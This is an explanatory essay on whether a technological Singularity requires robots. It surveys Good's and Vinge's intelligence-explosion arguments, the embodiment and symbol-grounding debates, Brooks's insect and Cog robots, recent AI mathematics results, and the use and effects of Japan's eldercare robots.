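# Robotics, recursive self-improvement and whether a Singularity needs robots

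## What the question means and the argument that AI comes first

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence, or technology-enhanced human intelligence, exceeds ordinary human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Most accounts of it rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build even better ones. If that process made AI progress very fast, the result would be an intelligence explosion. People who take the Singularity seriously disagree about what it would require. Some think the central requirement is AI that can improve AI, and that robots are optional or come later. Others think that intelligence needs a body, or that runaway progress would stall without machines to do physical work.

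A robot is a machine that acts on the physical world. Its sensors, such as cameras, take in information about the surroundings, and its controller turns that information into commands for its actuators, such as motors, which produce movement or force. The controller may be an AI system or something much simpler. Not all AI systems control robots; a language model in a data centre, for example, takes in text and produces text. General AI means AI that can do the range of intellectual work that people can do, with or without a body.

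The word "singularity" has had several meanings. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in a 1950s conversation about accelerating technology, apparently without meaning superhuman minds. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, described a merger of human and machine intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "technological singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion, a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity. In mathematical models, a singularity occurs when a quantity rises without limit by a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the word only in that sense, and its author doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this, since something the model leaves out would stop the rise first.

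### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

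The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. If building AI were a manual craft, like blowing glass, a machine could outthink everyone alive and still be no good at making its successor.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, though. The argument depends on each machine designing a better one, but the definition doesn't fix how much better each would be or how long each round would take. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts even cases where the gains soon dwindle as recursive self-improvement. Good's premise also covers only designing a machine, not building it. A successor that is just a program can run on existing computers, but if it needs new chips, somebody has to make them. Good considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its own replacement, and answered that the machine could improve itself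 gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He didn't say who would deliver and install the equipment, which is work that robots might do.

Good took a middle position on whether machine intelligence needs a body. He thought the machine in his 1965 paper would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and learn by reward and punishment, much as a child does, provided that its makers connected the network properly to its inputs and outputs. He thought it would be easier to teach if it were "somewhat of a robot", because what a robot does is concrete, so a body would be helpful but not essential. But two of his other views fit the idea that minds grow out of bodies. He found a baby's early familiarity with the world of objects more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development, and he expected most of the struggle to lie in matching the intelligence of an ape.

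In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively. Robots appear only after this, as "low-grade" machines that the main machines have designed. Their "brains" would probably be housed in the main machines and communicate constantly with their bodies. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

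### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "Singularity" together with Good's explosion. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and would have been surprised to see the event before 2005 or after 2030. The essay lists four ways it might come about:

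- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Robotics is not among them. The first three depend heavily on better computer hardware. Vinge came closest to robotics with artificial limbs, which interested him only because connecting nerves to silicon was a step towards linking brains to computers.

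Gizmodo's summary of five scenarios that Vinge set out in 2008 includes "Digital Gaia", in which the world's embedded microprocessors form a network effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Vinge's *The Technological Singularity* (2010) describes this as an extreme spread of networked sensors, effectors (parts that act on the world) and logic through people and all their artefacts. Digital Gaia therefore has the parts of a robot, spread over a planet, but it would still be a Singularity because of its intelligence. In 1993 Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

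The same essay describes how the Singularity might fail to arrive. Computers would become very powerful and then stop improving, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing them. Progress would stop for lack of intellectual work rather than physical labor. Vinge thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

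### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

The statement "a Singularity needs robots" can mean three different things, and evidence against one of them may leave the other two untouched.

The question can be whether anyone can create general AI without robots. According to the embodiment thesis, nobody can, because intelligence requires a body through which a system senses and acts. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reports in *Post-Embodied AI* that expert opinion ranges from considering embodiment thoroughly unnecessary to considering it absolutely critical. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. It deliberately leaves out motor skills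 and touch, in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors. The nearest thing to a motor skill in the test is how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer, such as a virtual mouse. A system with no body could therefore score 100%, but the definition doesn't show that anyone could build such a system without giving it a body to learn with.

The statement can also mean that self-improvement cannot start, or cannot keep going, without robots. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and factories take many months to adopt the designs and produce a stock of the new chips. In the chip production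 loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories, and a new factory takes years to build. Robots are essential only to the chip production loop. Forethought calls software work "entirely virtual" and expects AI companies to automate it first. It classes chip design as virtual too, but notes that experiments in hardware research have to happen in the physical world. So self-improvement could quite possibly start without robots but later stall for lack of them.

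The statement can also mean that AI, even if superhuman at intellectual work such as proving theorems, cannot transform the physical world without robots. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computing might soon automate most of people's informational needs and still leave an even larger number of physical tasks for people to do, including construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

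### The argument that AI is the central requirement

The case that AI comes first draws on Good and Vinge, and it has four premises.

1. Intelligence defines the Singularity: what makes the period singular is that minds greater than human ones drive events.
2. People design AI on computers, so an AI system able to take over that work could do it without a body.
3. People can do the physical work that remains, such as building data centres and making chips.
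4. The dependence between the two technologies is lopsided. Capable AI would advance robotics, while better robot bodies would not by themselves advance AI.

The conclusion is that AI able to improve AI is the central requirement, and that robots are either optional or a product of it.

Two imagined worlds show the intuition behind the argument. In the first, engineers have perfected robot bodies, with hands as deft as a surgeon's and legs that never stumble, but nobody has built general AI. People control the robots remotely or write a separate program for each job. Goods get cheaper and dangerous jobs disappear, perhaps within a generation. But new ideas still come at the speed of human thought, and the robots don't help design a better mind. Even if everyone became rich, this world wouldn't meet Vinge's definition of a Singularity.

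The other world has general AI and no robots. The AI systems use existing computers to develop their successors. They also design chips, factories and robots, which people build. Software can change quickly, but physical construction is limited by the speed of human labour. This world probably gets robots before long, because the AI systems can design them and people can assemble the first ones, whereas the robot world has no such easy way to acquire general AI.

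The comparison is persuasive, but partly because of how it describes the robot world. Robots that needed a human operator or a new program for every task could not multiply on their own. But if they had narrow controllers, far short of general AI yet good enough to run a factory that builds more robots, production might grow explosively without a superhuman mind. The phrase "perfect robot bodies" leaves out the question of whether such controllers are possible without general AI.

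Payne (2014) took roughly this line in *The Singularity*, a short comment on the robotics site Robohub. Payne thought robots that build factories to build more robots, limited only by resources, were a much stronger candidate for a robotic singularity. That is an argument against premise 1, the claim that intelligence defines the Singularity. The term can be defined either way, since Vinge chose to put superhumanity at the centre and Payne chose not to. But the growth of robot-run industry would matter a great deal whichever definition we use.

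The embodiment thesis challenges premise 2, that AI could do the design work without a body. The objection is that although people now write AI software at a desk, they grew up with bodies, and a system that had never had one might never become intelligent enough to replace them. The thesis also challenges the second half of premise 4, that better bodies would not advance AI. Good's remark that a robot would be easier to teach is a milder objection of the same kind. The words "by themselves" partly protect premise 4, because even a perfect arm would not advance AI unless it were attached to something that could learn from its movements.

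Premise 2 also faces an objection unrelated to bodies. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, where the system amplifies its own output until it produces noise. On this view, something outside the loop has to supply variety and a signal of what counts as better. A computer can automatically check answers in code and mathematics, but not the choice of a research question. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers. The agents could set up experiments but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. If Salvaggio is right, AI cannot improve itself alone, but that does not mean it needs robots, because the outside signal could come from human researchers, customers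 or laboratory results that people type in.

Premise 3, that people can do the remaining physical work, is plausible because people do that work now, but the argument also requires that they can do it fast enough, and for as long as self-improvement depends on it. If software improves in months and a chip factory takes years to build, human builders may become the slowest part of the process, and an intelligence explosion that needed many more chips would have to wait for them. Whether people can work fast enough depends largely on how far software can improve while running on existing chips.

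The premises also do not fully support the word "AI" in the conclusion. Premise 1 requires superhuman intelligence, but in three of the four routes on Vinge's 1993 list, that intelligence does not come from an AI system working alone. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI. Good thought that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. The four premises can make AI central to the kind of Singularity most people now discuss, in which AI systems design their successors, but they do not make it the only conceivable route. A Singularity that arrived through brain interfaces or biology would not obviously need robots either.

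## Robots built on the theory that intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent much of the 1980s and 1990s trying to build intelligence by starting with the body. He thought that reasoning depends on abilities to perceive and move that evolved much earlier, and that symbols mean nothing to a system with no connection to the physical world. If he was right, robots would have to come before general AI.

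Brooks was reacting against an older kind of robot. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes three examples: Shakey, built in the late 1960s at the research institute SRI, the Cart at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. Each one used its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, made a plan using the model and then followed the plan. Researchers simplified the surroundings and let the robots use big computers that didn't have to fit on board, but the robots were still very slow. Most of the computing went into perception and building the model. The model could also go wrong when the world changed. The Cart lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun during its long runs.

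Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model," and he wanted a robot to keep consulting its sensors rather than rely on a complete internal model.

### How simple reflexes made a robot walk

Brooks called his control system the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a useful behaviour. The engineer gets one layer working before adding the next, and a new layer can override signals in an older one without anyone having to rewrite the older layer. Allen, the first robot of this kind, had a layer that used sonar to keep away from people and furniture. A higher layer picked a destination and moved the robot towards it, and didn't need to handle obstacles because the lower layer did.

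A later robot with six legs shows the method in more detail. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, described a machine 35 centimetres long that weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to raise and lower it. The controller was a network of 57 small programs called finite state machines. Such a program is always in one of a few states, and it changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Walking came from a handful of reflexes:

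1. Two programs for each leg hold its motors in set positions, so the robot stands up.
2. A reflex puts down any leg that is in the air.
3. Another reflex swings a raised leg forward.
4. A single program adds up how far forward all six legs are. When one leg swings forward, this program makes the legs on the ground push back a little, and the body moves forward.
5. One more program tells the legs when to lift. If it lifts them three at a time, the robot walks with the tripod gait familiar from insects.

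This took 32 of the 57 programs, and only two of the 32 dealt with more than one leg. The robot could now walk, but it pitched and rolled badly on rough ground, so Brooks added more layers. One made a leg back off when it pressed too hard on something. Another stopped the legs from backing off when that would make the body sag. Brooks tested the robot on a flat surface with one obstacle five centimetres high, and measured the standard deviation of its pitch sensor readings over 12 seconds. It fell from 3.59 to 2.33 with the first addition and to 1.92 with the second, on the sensor's own scale. The last layers used infrared sensors to keep the robot still until something moved nearby, and then to turn it towards the movement. It could follow a person who walked slowly, although its controller had no representation of a person. The whole robot had about one kilobyte of working memory.

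Herbert, another robot from the same laboratory, collected soda cans. Its control modules sent each other no messages, and it kept nothing in memory for more than three seconds. A laser scanner steered the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal that a can was there. The hand closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. To get home, the robot followed one set of turning rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were holding something. It seemed to an onlooker to be planning routes and making maps, but it did neither. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, but Brooks reports only one final run in which it did the whole job. Its chips worked loose at least every 15 minutes or so.

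Brooks rejected a complete central model of the world that the rest of the system had to use, but he denied critics' claim that he wanted robots with no internal representation at all. Another of the laboratory's robots, Toto, recorded landmarks as it wandered around offices and used the resulting map to find its way.

These robots were good evidence that moving around competently takes much less modelling and computing than researchers had assumed. They are little evidence about general AI, because apart from fetching soda cans, none of them did anything an insect couldn't do. They were also poor learners. One early six-legged robot learned the tripod gait in a minute or two, using negative feedback from a switch on its belly, but nobody in the laboratory had got a robot to learn an entirely new behaviour.

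Brooks nevertheless believed that the approach could be extended to human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge without anyone programming them. His main reason was that perception and movement took far longer to evolve than reasoning, which he thought depended on them. This history is some evidence for his view, but evolution had to produce an animal that could feed itself at every step. An engineer's intermediate designs don't have to feed themselves, and an engineer can also start from everything people have written down. Brooks was more careful in places, writing that whether he was right was an empirical question, and that nobody could yet assume that either his approach or the traditional one was necessary for intelligence.

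### Cog, the robot that was supposed to grow up

*Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) proposed moving from insect-like robots almost directly to a humanoid one. The humanoid, later called Cog, would "learn to 'think'" by using its bodily experience to do more and more abstract tasks. The plan drew on a theory from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson that abstract thought grows out of physical experience. According to this theory, when people "confront" a fact or "base" one idea on another, the abstract meanings of those words come from their physical meanings.

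Under this theory, Cog needed a torso like a person's so that it could lean, lose its balance and relax. Brooks and Stein wanted strain gauges on the spine to measure posture and load, and heat sensors on the motors to indicate how hard the body had been working. These readings would be the basis for metaphors.

Their timetable ran from September 1993 to September 1997. It started with eye movements, then moved on to hand tracking, grasping, recognising faces and taking turns in making sounds. The later stages included "proto language", "imagination" and "multiple-drafts emergence", a reference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness. Dennett was on the team, and he listed speech among the talents Cog would have in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*. Brooks and Stein said they could only scratch the surface, and that the main benefit would come from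 trying.

In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) reported their progress on Cog, a robot that was humanoid from the waist up and could move in 21 independent ways. Cog had learned to flick its eyes to an object, and then reused what it had learned to point at the object with its arm. It also used vision to train its sense of where sounds came from, since things that make noise often move. One of the team's robot heads could find a face and copy a nod or a shake.

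A separate rhythmic program drove each joint in Cog's arms, adjusting its timing to the forces it sensed there, and no signals passed between the joints. When Cog held nothing, its two arms moved out of step. When it held a Slinky, the pull of the spring coordinated them, so the toy provided part of the control.

The learning was also fairly robust to a change of body. MIT News reported that after the researchers gave Cog a new head with completely different mechanics, they reran the same software and the robot relearned its eye movements.

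All of these are sensorimotor skills. By 1998 the team's timetable had ended, and its list of achievements did not include language or imagination. The team still listed how such a robot might learn to communicate with people as an open question. Brooks and colleagues said they had components of higher-level behaviours and were beginning to put them together. In a later article, *Humanoid Robots*, Adams, Breazeal and colleagues conceded that robots in general were still far from the intelligence and flexibility of fictional ones.

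Cog is decent evidence that a humanlike body was not enough to produce intelligence with the computers and learning methods of the 1990s. It is very weak evidence about whether a body is necessary. Someone who believes intelligence needs a body can blame the failure on too little computing power or clumsy hands. If Cog had learned to talk, a sceptic could have said that a computer with no body might have done it too. Systems without bodies are more informative about whether AI can do without one.

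### The case that a body is necessary

The philosophical core of the embodiment thesis is the symbol grounding problem, named after a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese could look up any character, but the definition would only lead to more characters they didn't understand. A computer that relates symbols only to other symbols seems to be in the same position. Something has to connect at least some of the symbols to the things they stand for.

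Brooks thought that only a physical connection to the world could end this chain of definitions, and that for an agent that didn't perceive and take part in the world, "everything is random symbols". This goes further than the dictionary example, which shows only that symbols need some connection to things outside themselves. A camera, a thermometer or a conversation with someone who knows the answer might provide that connection, so Brooks also had to assume that only a body could provide it.

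He also had a more practical reason for building robots: researchers could easily fool themselves with simulations. In a real room, with friction and bad lighting, some problems that had looked important disappeared and others that had looked trivial became serious. That is a good reason to test robots in the world. It supports the claim that a body helps, which hardly anyone disputes, but does not show that a body is necessary.

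Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) put forward the stronger claim in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They point out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees and dolphins is evolutionarily continuous with that of people. They also think that an agent that explores its surroundings, changes them and experiences the consequences will acquire a kind of understanding, with meaningful rewards and punishments, that lets it adapt when conditions change.

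The first argument is weak because it generalizes from a single case. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) notes that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so we need some way to separate what any general intelligence requires from what ours happens to have. Humans also breathe, for example, but that doesn't show that general intelligence requires breathing. The argument about exploration is better because it is based on something a body does for a learner, though it leaves open whether something else could do the same thing.

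Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as a physical, biological or simulated system that is autonomous and exchanges information with an environment through sensors and actuators. By that definition, a virtual animal in a physics simulator has a body. So even if their hypothesis is true, general AI might not need robots.

They also suggest that embodiment may be key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already be showing, to "actual" general intelligence. This distinction matters less for the Singularity than it might to a philosopher of mind. If a simulated intelligence could do the same research as an actual one, it could improve AI just as well.

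A 2026 article in *Neuron* by researchers from the University of Southern California (USC), the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google DeepMind starts with errors that current AI models make. In one example, described in the USC news story *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), people easily see a walking person in a cluster of moving dots, but AI systems struggle and may mistake the dots for a constellation. The article's lead author, Akila Kadambi, attributes such failures to a lack of real-world experience.

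The failure alone doesn't show that AI needs a body, since training on more video of people walking might also fix it. Kadambi and colleagues mainly propose "internal embodiment", which doesn't require a robot either. They mean that AI should have something like the internal states that regulate a living body, so that it would register uncertainty and limited resources and would seek more information instead of guessing. They say that better simulation of what those states do would be enough, without copying human biology. Much of the modern case for embodiment therefore calls for much less than a robot like Cog.

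### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept Harnad's grounding problem but reject Brooks's view that solving it requires a body. They define a symbol as grounded when it is tied, consistently and causally, to something outside the system of symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They argue that a body is one way to get grounding, but that an agent could also get it from a digital environment that has its own rules and responds to the agent's actions.

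They looked at five established definitions of intelligence and extracted four properties which, taken together, would satisfy any of them. They then argue that an agent could have each property without a body:

- *Motivation.* An agent needs to rank some states of the world as better than others. Symbols alone supply no ranking, so this takes grounding, but the ranking can come from outside in the form of a goal or a reward.
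- *Prediction.* This doesn't even take grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns.
- *Understanding causes.* An agent has to act and see what changes. It needs an environment with stable rules, which could be a computer system.
- *Learning from experience.* An agent needs to tell good results from bad ones and adjust. Programs have taught themselves to play Go and chess at a superhuman level without touching a board.

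Several theories hold that biological intelligence may have grown out of the struggle to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could also produce intelligence.

As an example, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server with internet access. It uses files as its memory and writes code to make its own tools. A cooperative human sets it goals and carries out its instructions, but all the ideas have to come from the model. Asked to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline, it might sell bug fixes or small programs, then do more of whichever work earned the most. The human would transfer money and get it onto websites that block bots. They think that such an agent, in the best implementation, could do tasks as complex as its human helper could.

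In this thought experiment, a server with an assistant who has a body replaces I. J. Good's robot that would be easier to teach. This doesn't ruin the argument, because the assistant contributes no ideas, but the agent still depends on someone else's hands and eyes. Its training also depends on people with bodies, since they wrote the text. The thought experiment gives no reason to think that intelligence could arise in a world where nothing had ever had a body, but proposals to build AI don't require that.

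A larger gap lies between the four properties and the conclusion. A chess program learns from experience and a language model predicts, but these examples do not show that one system without a body could have all four properties at a human level, over the whole range of intellectual work. The argument relies on a merely imagined agent to fill this gap.

Ma and Narayanan's argument also depends partly on how they define intelligence. They respond to the objection that a system without a body would lack physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall or slip. They answer that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so a digital agent doesn't need that intuition. But one of the five definitions they started from refers to achieving goals in a *wide range* of environments. A system that was brilliant online but hopeless with objects would seem to fall short of that definition,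 and it might also be a poor engineer.

Their second answer is that a system could, in principle, learn physical intuition from images and sound. They concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to do it. They even expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to build. This is a big concession about a technology that people are trying to build now. If AI needed a body in practice, robots would still be a prerequisite, even if a body were unnecessary in theory. The dispute therefore depends on what systems without bodies have learned so far.

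### What models learn without a body

According to Brooks, Alan Turing considered in 1948 whether intelligence needs a body. Turing thought some kinds did, such as learning languages, which seemed to depend too much on "sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible. He recommended starting with games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world. He was right about games, but machines turned out to be able to learn languages from text.

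Researchers still disagree about how much a model learns about the world when it learns language. Ma and Narayanan say the most widely accepted view is that a model trained only on text cannot get real-world meaning out of it, but they also cite experiments that point the other way. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave a language model the names of places and looked at the numbers inside the network. A simple linear formula could recover from those numbers roughly where each place was, so training on text had produced something like a map. A similar formula recovered when events had happened. Other researchers have found that systems can learn physical regularities such as gravity from images alone.

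A 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Qihui Xu and colleagues found a clearer limit when it compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. Some scales had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or arousing a word is. Others measured how much people experience what a word refers to through each sense, or through actions with a part of the body such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the first kind of scale, less close on the senses, and furthest off on movement. Models also trained on images did better on the scales related to vision.

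The embodiment thesis would predict roughly this result, because text seems to leave out part of what people know through their bodies. But the strong version has a harder time explaining the improvement from images, since those models were trained on pictures and still had no body. The study also measured how closely models resemble people, not how capable they are. A model could give odd answers about what feet do and still be very good at algebra.

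### Mathematics as a test

By the end of 2026 it was clear how good AI had become at mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), discussed AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI had released on November 23. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers much like the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the proofs show that calculating the permanent by adding and multiplying takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

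Less than two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar (December 2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, explains that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the main result.

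These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that perception and movement are a necessary basis for higher intellect, at least if each system has to acquire them for itself. The second is particularly striking because topology is about shape and space, where bodily experience might seem most useful. The model may well have inherited its spatial ideas from human mathematicians who got them by moving around, as a defender of Lakoff and Johnson could argue, but if a system can inherit these ideas by reading, it doesn't need a body to have them.

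The results also count against Ma and Narayanan's expectation that AI would arise first from embodiment, while supporting their main argument. Lean is a good example of a digital environment that gives corrective feedback. It accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, however convincing they sound, without needing a physical world.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because it needs little contact with the outside world, like Turing's games and codes. Each problem was already precisely stated, and mathematicians had decided long ago that it was worth solving. So the results don't show whether AI can choose its own research questions, which Salvaggio doubts, or whether a model without a body can learn from experiments that are slow, expensive and ambiguous. They are not evidence about physical intuition either. Research on AI software shares some of these advantages,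 since the experiments run on computers and many of the results are numbers. Designing a chip factory shares fewer, because the designer has to foresee how chemicals, machines and tired technicians will behave, and no proof checker can verify that the plan will work.

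## Japan's robots for care of the elderly

Brooks built robots to find out how intelligence works, whereas the Japanese government has funded care robots because Japan has too few people to look after its elderly. These robots are still a useful case, because if building and using robots did much to advance AI, we should see some sign of it after about two decades of public support in a country with a strong robotics industry.

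### Why Japan paid for them

People aged 65 and over made up 29.3% of Japan's population in 2024. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official estimates that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work strains the back and pays badly. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, compared with an average minimum wage of 902 yen. In December 2024 the nursing sector had 4.25 vacancies for every applicant, compared with 1.22 in the whole economy, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (2025).

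Japan has also restricted immigration. In 2023 it had about 57,000 foreign care workers, less than 3% of the care workforce. The anthropologist James Wright (2019), in *Robots vs migrants?*, challenged the common description of the government as choosing between robots and migrants, and Vogt and Koenig point out that many homes try several remedies at once. Neither robots nor migrants have ended the staff shortage. In a survey of 933 special nursing homes, where residents usually stay for the rest of their lives, 管野 (2025), in *2024年度特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について*, found that 62.0% employed foreign workers and 69.0% were short of staff.

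In 2013 two ministries began choosing tasks for care robots, such as lifting and communication, and subsidising companies to develop robots for those tasks. From 2015 some prefectures also subsidised care homes' purchases of robots. In 2017 these purchase subsidies typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot, and by 2019 all but four of the 47 prefectures offered them.

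Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, an article about Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that the government invested a total of $300 million over about twenty years. That is only about $15 million a year, so if the programme failed, it might not prove much about what robots can do.

### What the machines do

The most common care "robots" are monitoring systems, such as a sensor under the mattress that tracks a resident's sleep, or one that warns staff when someone has left the bed or fallen. A sensor that only sends alerts has no real actuator, and most engineers would hesitate to call it a robot. This affects how to interpret statistics on care robots, because monitoring systems make up a large part of them.

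Lifting aids fit the name better. Some are frames that the carer wears. One model of HAL, made by Cyberdyne, detects the faint electrical signals that accompany the wearer's muscle activity and uses motors to support the lower back. Others stand on the floor. With one called Hug, the resident leans forward onto a padded support, the machine raises them, and a carer wheels them to a chair or toilet. Both kinds need a person there the whole time.

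In 2015 the research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a 140-kilogram robot with a bear's face. Robear could lift a person out of bed and into a wheelchair in its arms. Its joints gave way a little when something pushed on them, and rubber touch sensors helped it control how hard it pressed. It remained a research prototype.

Other robots are meant to keep people company. Paro, which looks like a baby seal, moves and cries when someone touches or talks to it. It can learn a new name, and it tends to repeat whatever it was doing when someone stroked it. Pepper, a wheeled humanoid from SoftBank, talks, gestures and can lead exercises.

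The most ambitious machine is AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid at Waseda University in Tokyo. In a demonstration in February 2025, it put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side, which carers do to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. It can also help someone sit up or put on socks, and it can scramble eggs and fold laundry. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, told reporters that humanoids elsewhere rarely touch people, and that a robot that does must be safe and fit each movement to the individual. He didn't expect AIREC to be ready for care homes until around 2030, and expected it to cost at least 10 million yen ($67,000) at first.

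### What happened when the robots arrived

Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home. In an interview for AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, he said he wanted to see how staff cared for residents before the robots arrived, how they used Hug, Paro and Pepper, and what happened after the robots were gone.

The carers were not enthusiastic about the robots. Asian Robotics Review reports that they wanted to care with their own hands, and that some thought it disrespectful to move elderly people as a forklift moves goods. Carers also talked to residents constantly, even while lifting them or brushing their teeth, and this built their relationship. Wright noticed that some of the robots' makers visited the home without talking to residents and showed little interest in most of the staff. An engineer who sees lifting as moving a heavy object could easily overlook the conversation that goes with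 it.

This was only one home, so it is much better evidence of why robots disappoint than of how often they do. Surveys of robot use differ a lot. The same article says barely 10% of care facilities have and use robots, but Eggleston and colleagues found that 17.6% of nursing homes used some kind of robot in 2016 and 26% in 2017. Much of the difference is probably due to which types of facility were surveyed, since services that visit people at home have little use for a bed alarm.

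More recent figures come from the *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026) of Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, a survey of all kinds of care services in autumn 2025. About 35% of the 19,606 services replied. The first column of figures below covers residential and overnight services, and the other two cover every surveyed service that had bought the equipment.

| Equipment | Residential and overnight services that have it | Buyers that no longer use it | Average cost per unit (yen) |
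|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | 250,000 |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3,320,000 |
| Lifting and transfer aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 |
| Aids for moving around | 4.4% | 11.8% | 520,000 |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% | 390,000 |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | 420,000 |

Nearly every buyer keeps its monitoring equipment, but almost a fifth have stopped using lifting or communication devices. Wright's carers were therefore not unusual, though most buyers still use the machines. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the survey.

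Monitoring had spread from 30.0% of residential and overnight services in fiscal 2022. Use of software for jobs such as keeping care records rose even faster, from 10.2% to 56.4%, and it is now the most common care technology in Japan. The jump is so large that a change in what services counted may explain part of it.

The monitoring systems change how people work. Among the services using them, 40.4% had replaced fixed night rounds with visits that depend on each resident's condition, and 35.8% made fewer rounds. But only 3.3% had cut the number of staff on duty at night.

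### Robots and staffing

Counting robots doesn't show their effect, because care homes that buy them may already differ from those that don't. A home might buy robots because it can't find carers, and a simple comparison would then make it look as though robots reduce staffing.

Eggleston and colleagues used the purchase subsidies to get around this problem. Prefectures planned to subsidise different numbers of robots, and the differences seemed to have little to do with local labour markets. The researchers first estimated how much the planned subsidies raised a home's chance of having a robot, then tested whether homes that were more likely to have robots because of the subsidies also had more staff. Economists call an outside influence used this way an instrumental variable.

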